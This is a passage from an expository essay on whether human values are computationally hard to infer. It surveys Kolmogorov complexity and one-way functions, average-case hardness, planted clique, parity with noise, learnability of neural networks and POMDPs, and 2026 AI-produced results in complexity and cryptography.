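The worlds with one-way functions differ from those without them in how hard it is, on average, to compute $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints the string $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average. "Mildly" means that, for some polynomial $p$, every fast method gets $K^t$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings for all large enough $n$. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit at least slightly larger than $n$, even if the method must find a shortest program as well as its length.

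If we write Ana's left and right turns as a string of zeros and ones, the shortest fast program that prints the string is the simplest usable account of her behaviour. So the theorem is about whether an observer can find such accounts.

Suppose first that there are no one-way functions. Consider the function that takes a number $\ell$ and a string of bits, runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for the permitted time, and returns $\ell$ and the program's output. This function is easy to compute, so an efficient algorithm can invert it. To find the shortest fast program for a string $z$, we can use that algorithm to look for a program of length 1 that prints $z$, then one of length 2, and so on until it finds one.

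The inverter is reliable only on outputs that the function tends to produce, so the function must produce random strings like $z$ often enough. It does, because every $n$-bit string has a program of at most $n+c$ bits, for some constant $c$, that contains the string itself. The function therefore produces each string, together with the length of its shortest program, at least $1/((n+c)\,2^c)$ times as often as coin tosses produce the string. With $n=100$ and $c=10$, an inverter that fails once in a hundred million attempts gives a wrong answer for at most about one string in 900.

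For the other direction, suppose one-way functions exist. Then pseudorandom generators exist too. A generator's output has a short description (the seed plus the generator's code), and a random string almost never does. A method that computed $K^t$ correctly on every string could therefore tell the two apart, which is supposed to be infeasible. This argument can fail if the method sometimes errs, because its errors could fall on exactly the generator's outputs. These can be very rare: a generator that stretches 100 bits to 300 produces only one string in $2^{200}$. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator that adds only a few bits and loses very little of the seed's randomness. If it added ten bits and lost nothing, its outputs would be about a thousandth of all strings, and a method that failed on one string in a million would have to be right on at least 99.9% of them.

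This theorem averages over strings of coin tosses, which nobody's behaviour resembles. For 1,000 tosses, estimating the description length as about 1,000 bits is correct to within some 20 bits except once in a million times. The only hard part is doing slightly better, by spotting the rare string that looks random but has a shorter description. Dora's walk through the garden is such a string. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) mentions a later result that comes closer to real behaviour: one-way functions exist exactly when approximating description length is hard on average for some samplable distribution.

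Impagliazzo and Levin had shown that general-purpose prediction is feasible exactly when one-way functions don't exist. Liu and Pass also point out that this makes it feasible in exactly the worlds where $K^t$ is easy on average. Neither general-purpose prediction nor computing $K^t$ on average separates Ana's values from her planner.

The theorem also clarifies what theorists would have to prove to rule out Pessiland, namely that if $K^t$ is easy on average, so is every NP problem. To rule out Heuristica as well, they would have to prove that if $K^t$ is easy on average, every NP problem is easy in all cases.

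### From the worst case to the average

The most direct way to rule out Heuristica would be a reduction that turns any method that usually works into one that always works. Some problems outside NP have such reductions, including computing the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. Suppose a method computes the permanent correctly for 99.9% of random 10×10 tables, with all arithmetic done modulo some large prime. To find the permanent of a particular table $A$, we can choose a random table $B$ and run the method on $A+B, A+2B, \ldots, A+11B$. Each of these tables, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the method gets all eleven right with probability at least 98.9%. The permanent of $A+tB$ is a polynomial of degree 10 in $t$, so the eleven values determine it, and its value at $t=0$ is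 the permanent of $A$.

Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that this kind of reduction almost certainly can't work for NP-complete problems. Their theorem covers reductions that choose all their questions to the method in advance and don't depend on how the method works inside. According to the formal version in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013), coNP would be contained in NP/poly if such a reduction existed from an NP-hard problem to an NP problem on random instances. For the coffee machine, this would mean that whenever no setting of the switches works, there is a short proof of this, which can be checked using one hint of moderate size for each size of machine.

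That would also make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its third level. The hierarchy contains problems that alternate "some" and "every", such as whether some principle survives every argument Ana might hear. Most theorists expect each further alternation to produce harder problems. The barrier applies to every samplable distribution, and the same kind of reduction can't be used to prove that P ≠ NP implies one-way functions either.

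These results rule out only one style of proof, so they aren't evidence that we live in Heuristica. Reductions whose questions depend on earlier answers, or that use the method's code, remain possible.

*Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) gets past the barrier by using the fact that the average-case method is itself a fast program, and by reasoning about description lengths. Its main theorem concerns UP, the class of NP problems in which no instance has more than one solution. Exact preference inference would have this property if at most one allowed reward function ever fitted a record. As Hirahara stated the theorem in a talk, if some problem in UP takes more than $2^{o(n)}$ steps in the worst case, then some NP problem is hard on average. Here $o(n)$ is anything that grows more slowly than the input length $n$.

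*A Simpler Proof of the Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Polynomial Hierarchy* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2022) states a companion theorem that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved in $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps even in the worst case. If the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1 and $n=1{,}000$, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with $10^{301}$ for trying every 1,000-bit string. So if the whole hierarchy is easy on average, finding the rare principle that survives every argument could still be impractical, but it would be easier than exhaustive search.

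In this setting, Heuristica remains possible only in the gap between $2^{n/\log n}$ and a polynomial. According to *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026), eliminating that gap is equivalent to finding a certain reduction between two worst-case problems about computation itself, from the same family as $K^t$.

Hirahara and Nanashima identify a similar gap for Pessiland in their work on learning. In Pessiland, the coarse version of their question about whether a short principle fits Ana's judgements is easy on average, but the finer version isn't. One could therefore rule out Pessiland by showing that any fast method for the coarse version leads to a fast method for the finer one.

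Another obstacle is that Hirahara's 2018 result covers only methods that may give up but never err. It shows that if approximating $K^t$ is hard in the worst case, then it is hard on average for such methods. Liu and Pass's construction of one-way functions needs $K^t$ to be hard on average for methods that may also err, and they note that Hirahara left open whether his result extends to these.

Ilango and Lombardi propose to assume more than P ≠ NP and use obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it still runs but nobody can make sense of its code, as a general tool for turning worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. Earlier work showed that if a suitable form of obfuscation exists, worst-case hardness of NP is enough for one-way functions to exist. But the existence of such obfuscation is also unproved, and some of the best-known candidates themselves rest on cryptographic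 assumptions.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger relative of P ≠ NP. It held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the new bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed $k$, the algorithm solves $k$-SAT, in which each bracket has $k$ conditions, in time

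$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where $m$ is the number of brackets. The improvement over trying every setting is tiny at ordinary sizes. The table compares the exponents if all the hidden constants are 1, which they probably aren't.

| $n$ | Trying everything | New $k$-SAT bound | $n/\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ | $n$ | $n$ | $n/16$ |
| $2^{64}$ | $n$ | $0.75\,n$ | $n/64$ |
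| $2^{256}$ | $n$ | $0.5\,n$ | $n/256$ |

The last column is the exponent in Hirahara's theorem about the polynomial hierarchy. That theorem would be vacuous only if someone solved every problem in the hierarchy in $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps, and the new exponent is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$. Hirahara's $n$ is the length of the input, while the new exponent's $n$ is the number of variables. Naming $n$ different variables takes about $n\log n$ bits. Trying every setting therefore already solved 3-SAT on a formula of length $N$ in $2^{O(N/\log N)}$ steps, so Hirahara's hypothesis always needed problems harder than 3-SAT.

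The theorem about UP is a closer call, because it asks for a problem that can't be solved in $2^{o(n)}$ steps. Fortnow passes on an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux: if a standard machine can check solutions in $T$ steps, then the new algorithm leads to a method that finds one in

$$2^{\,O\left(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T}\right)}$$

steps. When checking takes time proportional to the input length, this is $2^{o(n)}$, so those problems can no longer support Hirahara's hypothesis. When checking takes $n^2$ steps, the exponent is far larger than $n$ and the bound is no help. UP allows any polynomial checking time, so this comparison leaves the hypothesis standing. A later theorem in the same line of work assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis itself, and that one has lost its premise.

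Fortnow also stresses that the algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about $2^n$ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. If 100 cities became 10,000 variables, even a much faster 3-SAT algorithm would take far more steps than solving the original problem directly. A subexponential method for all of NP would have to solve 3-SAT in $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ steps, and the new algorithm is not close to that fast.

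For preference inference, the coffee machine problem is now slightly less hard in the worst case, but results that rest only on NP-hardness are unchanged. More importantly, the refutation makes failed searches less convincing as evidence, since many theorists believed the hypothesis because decades of attempts had failed to find a faster algorithm. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the refutation and 95% after it. That small drop seems reasonable, because the new algorithm is still enormously far from a polynomial-time one.

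### A lower bound for a weaker kind of computer

Aaronson went back up to 96% in November, when Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, with OpenAI following the same day. This is the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. It concerns circuits that can only add and multiply numbers. Small circuits of this kind can compute the determinant, which is the permanent with minus signs on half of its terms. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an $n\times n$ table needs circuits of size at least

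$$2^{\,\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)},$$

which eventually exceeds every polynomial. With a constant of 1, it passes $n^2$ once $n$ is above 256, but doesn't pass $n^{10}$ until $n$ is above $2^{1000}$.

Computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, and the exact posterior probability of a set of values is a ratio of such counts. But an observer needs only approximate probabilities and isn't limited to adding and multiplying. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates how much weaker algebraic circuits may be. Deciding whether a logical formula is ever true is NP-complete, but you can quickly test whether an algebraic circuit ever outputs a nonzero value by plugging in random numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't separate P from NP or exclude any of the five worlds. But it shows that a proof can rule out every small circuit of some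 powerful kind, which made Aaronson a little more confident.

### Attacks on cryptography

The other 2026 results concern particular candidates for one-way functions and public-key cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and several new encryption standards rely on lattice problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. The standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the keys smaller. At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on the subject, produced by an internal version of its Claude model. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

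In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The speed-up appears as each structured component grows, but the standards keep the size of each component fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more of them. So the result matters mainly for theory. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson concludes that the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and warns that people often improve the constants in such algorithms.

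Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. A failed attempt by a strong attacker is better evidence than one by a weak attacker, but we would need to know how hard the attacker tried, which CIRG has asked AI companies to publish. Impagliazzo's worlds concern ordinary computers, so a purely quantum attack doesn't change which world is ours. The classical attacks that CIRG briefly mentions are more relevant in principle. They use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis against structured lattices, but are only slightly faster than exponential.

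On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, but withheld the methods and the names of the systems. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

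RSA depends on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product, the standard example of a one-way function. If the companies have found a polynomial-time way to do that, the function is not one-way. If they have found a faster attack that still takes more than polynomial time, it may matter a great deal to banks without changing which world we live in. Outsiders can't yet tell which kind of attack it is. Either way, Minicrypt only requires that some one-way function exist. Losing some public-key systems would mostly affect whether we live in Cryptomania, and that makes little difference to an outside observer trying to infer someone's values.

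*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that rumours spread in late November, before any of these announcements, that AI models were close to settling P versus NP. As of 5 December, nobody had published a proof that P does or doesn't equal NP, or that one-way functions do or don't exist.

### Optiland

Fortnow thinks the formal question matters less in practice than it used to. In a 2022 article he argued that we were heading for "Optiland", where learning systems deliver most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptography survives. He returned to the idea in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), after AI had produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems. He had hoped for a system that could fill in the details of his proofs, and admits he did not imagine that within five years AI would find the proofs itself. He now struggles to name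 real problems, apart from breaking codes, that still need P = NP.

Optiland is compatible with Minicrypt and Cryptomania, so it isn't a sixth world. In Optiland, a learned method might correctly infer the values of nearly everyone and still do no better than chance on Dora's. Fortnow's examples are mostly problems where we can recognise success, such as finding a proof. Inferred values are harder to check, so progress on his examples is only indirect evidence about preference inference.

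In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, the writer says he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. Such a proof has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including a neural network with any possible setting of its weights, and we barely understand why neural networks work as well as they do. He sees no promising approach, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP didn't supply one that can handle the full power of ordinary computation.

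A reader called Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. He added that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, once looked hopeless for a similar reason, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Fortnow's argument shows that the problem is hard, but it is weaker as a forecast, and he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

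Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, takes the opposite view. The day after the news about VP and VNP, OpenAI proved that multiplying two $n\times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^{9/4}$ steps and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and he wrote that he now felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". That feeling rests on a few weeks of results, but they include lower bounds that researchers had failed to prove for decades. Even if he is right, a proof would eliminate only Algorithmica. P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for secure cryptography, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Every call*, so we still wouldn't know whether a fast process can produce people whose values no efficient observer can infer.

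## Where hard cases could arise without anyone designing them

Nobody designed ordinary people's values to be hard to infer, unlike Dora's walk, which follows a cryptographer's scheme for hiding things. But several well-studied problems seem hard even when their instances are generated purely at random, and some of them also appear in simple models of a person.

### A hidden group in a random network

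In the planted clique problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of $n$ points is linked. Then $k$ of the points are picked at random and every pair among them is linked, which makes them a clique. The task is to find this clique.

The largest cliques that occur by chance in a random network of $n$ points have about $2\log_2 n$ points. Once the planted clique is clearly larger than that, the data determine which points belong to it. In a network of a million points, the planted clique must have a little over 40 points.

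Fast methods need a much larger clique. The simplest one, which Luděk Kučera proposed in 1995, picks the points with the most links. In a network of a million points, each point has about 500,000 links, give or take 500, and belonging to a clique of $k$ points adds about $k/2$. A clique of 10,000 adds about 5,000 links to each member, so its members have the most links, but a clique of 100 adds only about 50, which is much smaller than the random variation.

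*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) compares the cleverer methods that followed and adds faster ones. *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem* (2019) describes a much slower method that works as soon as the data determine the answer. The table shows what these methods need for a million points if the hidden constants are 1.

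| Clique size | For a million points | Running time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\log_2 n$ | 40 | $n^{O(\log n)}$ | $10^{120}$ |
| $0.076\sqrt n$ | 76 | $n^{4.2}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| $0.332\sqrt n$ | 332 | $n^{2.37}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| $0.607\sqrt n$ | 607 | $n^{2}$ | $10^{12}$ |

Halving the clique's size multiplies the running time by roughly $n$. So there is a polynomial-time method for cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of $\sqrt n$, but nobody has found one for cliques whose size grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

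Nobody has proved that the gap is real, so it could still close. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains that theorists can't derive it even from P ≠ NP. Instead, they prove that particular families of methods fail. One family uses weighted sums of the counts of small patterns, such as links or triangles. If $k$ grows like $n^a$ with $a$ above 1/2, counting links is enough to tell a network with a planted clique from one without. If $a$ is below 1/2, even counting patterns of nearly $(\log n)^2$ links doesn't work. The best known fast methods for such problems mostly belong to this family, so its failure is decent evidence that the problem is hard. But Wein also discusses counterexamples to the general conjecture that no other fast method does better.

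Apesteguia and Ballester's translation from networks to diners turns the planted clique problem into one of inferring a diner's preferences. Each point becomes a meal, and one ranking of dishes explains a set of meals exactly when all their points are linked. The planted clique is a set of $k$ meals at which the diner followed one ranking, while any other pair of choices conflicts about half the time. To learn that ranking, the observer has to find those meals.

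This diner isn't realistic, since each menu would list about half of all the dishes. The gap also appears only in long records, because the formulas $2\log_2 n$ and $0.332\sqrt n$ don't cross until around 6,000 meals. With a shorter record, an observer would lose little by using a fast method.

Wein adds that gaps like this occur in problems where the number of unknowns grows with the amount of data. If the number of unknowns stays fixed as data accumulate, the gaps tend to disappear. That is encouraging if a person's values come down to a few dozen weights that she applies everywhere, but less so if every new situation brings its own considerations. Even a fixed number of unknowns can be too large in practice, as with Dora's seed.

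### Random coffee machines

A random 3-SAT formula is a coffee machine whose manufacturer picked the conditions in each bracket by chance. A given setting of the switches satisfies a random bracket with probability 7/8, so with $n$ switches and $m$ brackets the expected number of working settings is

$$2^n\left(\tfrac78\right)^m .$$

This falls below 1 at about 5.2 brackets per switch. The true threshold is about 4.27, and above it there is almost never a working setting.

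Confirming that a particular machine has no working setting is much harder. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) reports that the best known fast methods need on the order of $n^{1.5}$ brackets for $n$ switches. With 1,000 switches, about 5,200 brackets make a working setting unlikely, but these methods need about 32,000 to rule one out. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no fast method can do this with any fixed number of brackets per switch. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is too slow to refute this conjecture, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

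Beth's wishes aren't hard to infer from a random machine with ten brackets per switch, because an observer who sees her walk away can assume that no setting works. For 1,000 switches, the chance of being wrong is below one in $10^{278}$. The task is hard only for an observer that must also recognise the rare exceptions. Close to the threshold, this shortcut fails because a random machine may well have a working setting, and solver programs also tend to be slowest there. Even so, the difficulty matters only if Beth searches better than the observer, as in the original example.

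### Odd, even and a little noise

Suppose 100 things might affect whether Ana goes out, such as rain or a phone call, and each happens on half of all mornings, independently of the rest. Ana has a private list of some of them. She goes out if an odd number of the things on her list have happened, except that on one day in ten, at random, she does the opposite. The observer sees which of the 100 things happened each morning and whether she went out, and wants to know what is on the list. This problem is called learning parity with noise.

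About 300 days of observation would almost always contain enough information to determine the list. Without the noise, the list would also be easy to find, because each day gives a linear equation (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0) and school algebra can solve the system. But that method adds equations together, which also adds up their errors. If each equation is right 90% of the time, the sum of ten is right only about 55% of the time.

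The observer can't find the list by gradually improving a guess either. A list with one wrong item predicts Ana's behaviour correctly on half of all days, the same as a list that is entirely wrong, so the observer can't tell when a guess is close. Michael Kearns's work in the 1990s led to the conjecture that no polynomial-time method can solve the problem, at least at some level of noise.

If parity with noise is hard for any list, it is hard for typical lists too, so hard cases don't require anyone to choose the list maliciously. Suppose a method worked for most lists but failed on Ana's. The observer could make up a random list and swap "went out" and "stayed in" in the record on every day when an odd number of things on that list happened. The altered record is exactly what Ana would have produced with a different, uniformly random list. The method would probably find that list, and the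 observer could then undo the change to recover Ana's.

Real people's choices rarely look like parity with noise. Rain usually makes someone less likely to go out whatever else has happened, and we can detect the effect by counting how often they go out on rainy and dry days over a long period. The greater worry is that parity with noise could be hidden inside a richer model of a person.

### Moods and half-seen surroundings

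A hidden Markov model is a chain of hidden states, such as moods. A table of probabilities governs each step from one state to the next, and each state produces something visible. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, let every step have its own table and give the learner many independent runs. The learner must find a model that produces nearly the same distribution of visible sequences as the chain does.

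They show that four hidden states are enough to contain parity with noise. Ana could go through the 100 things one at a time, remembering only whether the latest one happened and whether the count for her list is odd or even so far, which takes four states. The observer sees whether each thing happens and, at the end, whether she goes out. If parity with noise is hard, no efficient method can learn every model of this kind.

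They also prove that learning takes polynomial time if no table's determinant is too close to zero. The determinant is zero when a step destroys some of the information in the current state. In Ana's case, whether the latest thing happened no longer matters once she has updated the count.

If nature drew the tables at random, their determinants would almost never be exactly zero, but determinants close to zero are also a problem. Mossel and Roch describe a slight change to the hard tables that makes every determinant nonzero but is very difficult to detect. With 100 steps and a change of one part in a million, the observer would need on the order of 10,000 runs. They also point out that in many applications the number of hidden states varies along the chain, which makes many of the determinants zero. People forget details while keeping an overall impression, so the safe condition may fail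 for them. That alone doesn't make them hard cases, because a zero determinant only removes the guarantee.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for processes that build up an answer in simple random steps. If learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient method can learn all such processes from their inputs and final outputs alone. Someone who thinks in many small steps and shows only the resulting action would give an observer the same kind of data. The theorem implies that some of these processes are hard to learn, but it doesn't establish whether human thought is one of them.

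A person's limited view of the world can also make her values hard to infer. When Ana can't see from the corner whether the café is open, planning becomes hard in general, and so does testing a reward function by running her planner. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, found a natural condition that makes near-optimal planning much easier in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). The condition, called observability, requires different beliefs about the hidden state to lead to noticeably different observations. It holds at Ana's corner if the smell of coffee is much more likely when the café is open. The theorem covers every environment that meets the condition, however strangely the hidden state changes, and assumes no probability distribution over environments.

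Quasipolynomial time means roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps. With the constants set to 1, that is about 4 billion steps for 50 states and $10^{30}$ for 1,000. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) extends the result to an agent that must learn how the environment works while acting in it.

Golowich and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better, but their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible. It holds that 3-SAT with $n$ variables can't be solved in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Under that hypothesis, the lower bound for planning would probably be slightly weaker but still more than polynomial.

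Being able to check whether an environment is benign helps, but computing the best constant for which observability holds is NP-hard. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with decodability, a strictly weaker condition that also makes planning quasipolynomial. The best constant for decodability can be computed in polynomial time.

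### Values drawn at random

Daniely and Vardi studied a more direct model of values. Their neural network takes a list of $n$ numbers and returns a number between 0 and 1. The inputs could describe a situation, and the output could be how much the person likes it. The network has one layer of about $(\log n)^2$ units between input and output, or 100 units for $n=1{,}000$. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive. The network then adds up what the units pass on and caps the total at 1.

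The network's weights are drawn independently from a standard distribution, such as the normal or the uniform. The learner sees situations with the exact values the network gives them, which is far more information than an observer of behaviour gets. It must then predict the values of new situations with a mean squared error of at most 0.1. It may use any method and need not recover the weights.

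Daniely and Vardi prove that no efficient method can learn most of these networks under every distribution of situations. They assume that, for any power $n^d$, refuting random formulas with $n^d$ brackets is hard once each bracket contains enough conditions. This allows far more brackets than Feige's conjecture does. It follows that no property shared by at least 90% of these networks is enough to make them learnable. If some property of human values makes them easy to learn, it must be rare among random networks.

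Most of the difficulty in this theorem comes from the words "every distribution of situations", which let an adversary choose the situations after seeing the network. In *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) fixed the distribution first and then drew the network at random. They showed that most such networks can be learned in polynomial time to any fixed accuracy, for any fixed number of layers. This is because, on average over the weights, a polynomial of fixed degree comes close to the network's output, and such polynomials are easy to learn.

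Their guarantee is far from practical. For two layers, an error of 0.1 and the gentlest kind of unit their theorem allows, the upper bound on running time is the network's size raised to a power of about 1.25 million. With three layers, the power is about $10^{24}$. These are upper bounds, so the actual running time may be much lower.

People's situations clearly depend on their values, since people choose their jobs and friends, and advertisers choose what to show them. But the adversary in the hardness theorem picks situations specifically to make the network's values unpredictable, and nothing in ordinary life does that. The later theorem seems a better model of someone who grows up in an existing town, though it does not strictly cover someone who then moves to a town she likes better.

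Goldberg and colleagues describe heuristic learnability, a standard that averages over both the function to be learned and the inputs. They note that if it were possible to do slightly better than guessing by this standard for every samplable distribution of efficiently computable functions and of inputs, it would also be possible to predict almost perfectly for every such distribution. An argument that people are only partly predictable must therefore include some claim about people in particular.

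### Whether a brain resembles a random network

The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, while the brain has roughly $10^{14}$ connections or more. Genes can't specify each connection, so the brain's wiring must also depend on general rules of growth, on chance and on experience. Chance alone could make two people with the same genes and similar childhoods differ in many small ways. If the details that determine a person's values are mostly accidents of this kind, random weights are a reasonable first model of them.

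But some random networks would make useless brains. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that random networks with on-off units become exponentially harder to learn as layers are added. Once the number of layers grows faster than $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of input units, the outputs for up to $n^{1/4}$ different situations are independent over the random choice of weights. With 10,000 input units, a network's responses to any ten situations would look like ten coin tosses. A person with a brain like that might love one cup of coffee and hate the next because the spoon had moved. She couldn't learn from experience, so natural selection would presumably have eliminated such brains.

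A brain shaped by learning also has structure that random weights lack. Someone who came to like parks over twenty years acquired that taste through a physical process, from a limited amount of experience. This suggests the taste isn't too intricate, though her brain was also able to learn from its own signals of pleasure and pain, which an outside observer can't see.

Structured networks are not always easy to learn. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi mention earlier work showing that three-layer networks can be hard to learn even with normally distributed inputs and small random changes to all the weights. So if a brain had a hard structure, small random variations in its growth would not necessarily make it easy to learn. A brain probably doesn't resemble a random network in the ways that matter here, which weakens one argument for hardness but doesn't show that values are easy to infer.

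### Encryption, secrets and lies

Some problems in everyday life were designed to be hard. When Ana pays for lunch by phone, the signals her phone sends are infeasible to predict without its key. But they hide very little about her values, since an observer who can't predict them can still tell that she wants to buy lunch. It can therefore be easy to infer what someone wants without being able to predict every detail of their behaviour.

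Encrypted messages can mislead an observer by hiding what a person knows. If a friend writes to Ana that the park is closed, she will go to the café instead, and an observer who can't read the message may conclude that she prefers the café. But she will go to the park again on days when it is open, so the observer would keep mistaking her circumstances for her tastes only if hidden facts kept affecting her choices in the same way, as a secret debt or illness might.

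An encrypted diary is closer to Dora's walk. If Ana writes about what she most wants from life and encrypts the text with a strong key, the file may well contain enough information to determine what she wrote, but nobody without the key can read it in a reasonable time. Even so, her values stay hidden only if they leave no trace elsewhere. A love of parks affects where she walks, where she rents a flat and how she spends her Sundays. To hide it, she would have to disguise or give up most of the behaviour that makes it worth having. A wish about who should inherit her piano is much easier to hide, because it may affect nothing she does in public.

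People conceal important values when revealing them is dangerous. Someone who doubts her village's religion may attend every service for forty years. Her record may be identical to a believer's, in which case it can't be used to identify her values. If she occasionally slips, careful observers can usually recognise the slips, since few people can carry out a cryptographic scheme in their heads.

When people misstate their values, the problem is also mostly missing information. If Ana gives the wrong answer at random one time in ten, asking her the same question repeatedly soon reveals the right one, as long as the errors are independent. If she always praises her aunt's cooking out of politeness, asking again doesn't help. The observer needs to know how politeness works, or to see what Ana eats when her aunt is away. Random errors make inference computationally hard only when many considerations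 interact, as in the parity problem.

Concealment can hide a person's values, but mostly by keeping evidence out of the record. Modern encryption makes computational barriers common, but nearly all of them protect particular messages and facts rather than values. The exceptions occur when someone expresses a value only in encrypted form.

### Looking inside the head

If behaviour isn't enough, one might inspect the brain directly. Researchers who study artificial neural networks try something similar when they look for circuits, small groups of units that produce a given behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard this search is when the researcher has a perfect copy of the network.

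In one of their problems, the researcher is given a network, an input and a number $u$, and must find at most $u$ units that produce the same output as the full network on that input when everything else is removed. They prove this is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy, because even checking a proposed circuit seems to require a search. Several related problems are also NP-hard, including finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output. Limiting the number of layers doesn't make these problems easy.

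These are worst-case results, as Adolfi and colleagues say. The results also rule out fast methods that are right "in all but a small number of cases", but this doesn't establish hardness on average, because even a large number of failures can be a tiny share of all networks. No theorem in the paper concerns a distribution of trained networks, let alone of brains.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a benign structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. Current methods often give conflicting results, and the circuits they find may fail outside the examples used to find them. This evidence is relevant but weak, since better methods may exist. Earlier, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that without any practical obstacles, it would still be hard to understand a cognitive system even approximately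 through its circuits. Their proofs use abstract networks and also don't settle whether this is true of typical brains.

Some useful questions about circuits are easy to answer. Suppose a researcher will accept a circuit with unnecessary units, as long as it works and contains one known unit whose removal breaks it. She can list the units in any order and remove them from the front until the output changes. If removing every unit changes the output, a binary search over a network of 1,000 units takes about ten runs to find a point in the list where removing the next unit changes it.

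It is also easy to find all the units that are active in one set of situations and quiet in another by checking them one at a time. A researcher with recordings of Ana's brain from days when she got what she wanted and days when she didn't could quickly list the cells that are active on one kind of day and quiet on the other. But somebody would first have to sort the days, which requires already knowing what she wanted on each.

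## The reply that real people and environments are benign

Nobody has shown that ordinary people's values are hard to infer. Many people who know the hardness theorems suspect that real cases are benign, meaning that they have structure an efficient method can use even though the general problem is hard. Several arguments support this suspicion, and some are much better than others.

An argument made on LessWrong is that nobody selected human values to be hard to infer. This answers the coffee machine example and others that need a malicious designer, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect real cases to be easy. Planted clique and parity with noise seem hard on random instances, which nobody selected to be hard either. To expect real cases to be easier, we would need to know what they have that random ones lack.

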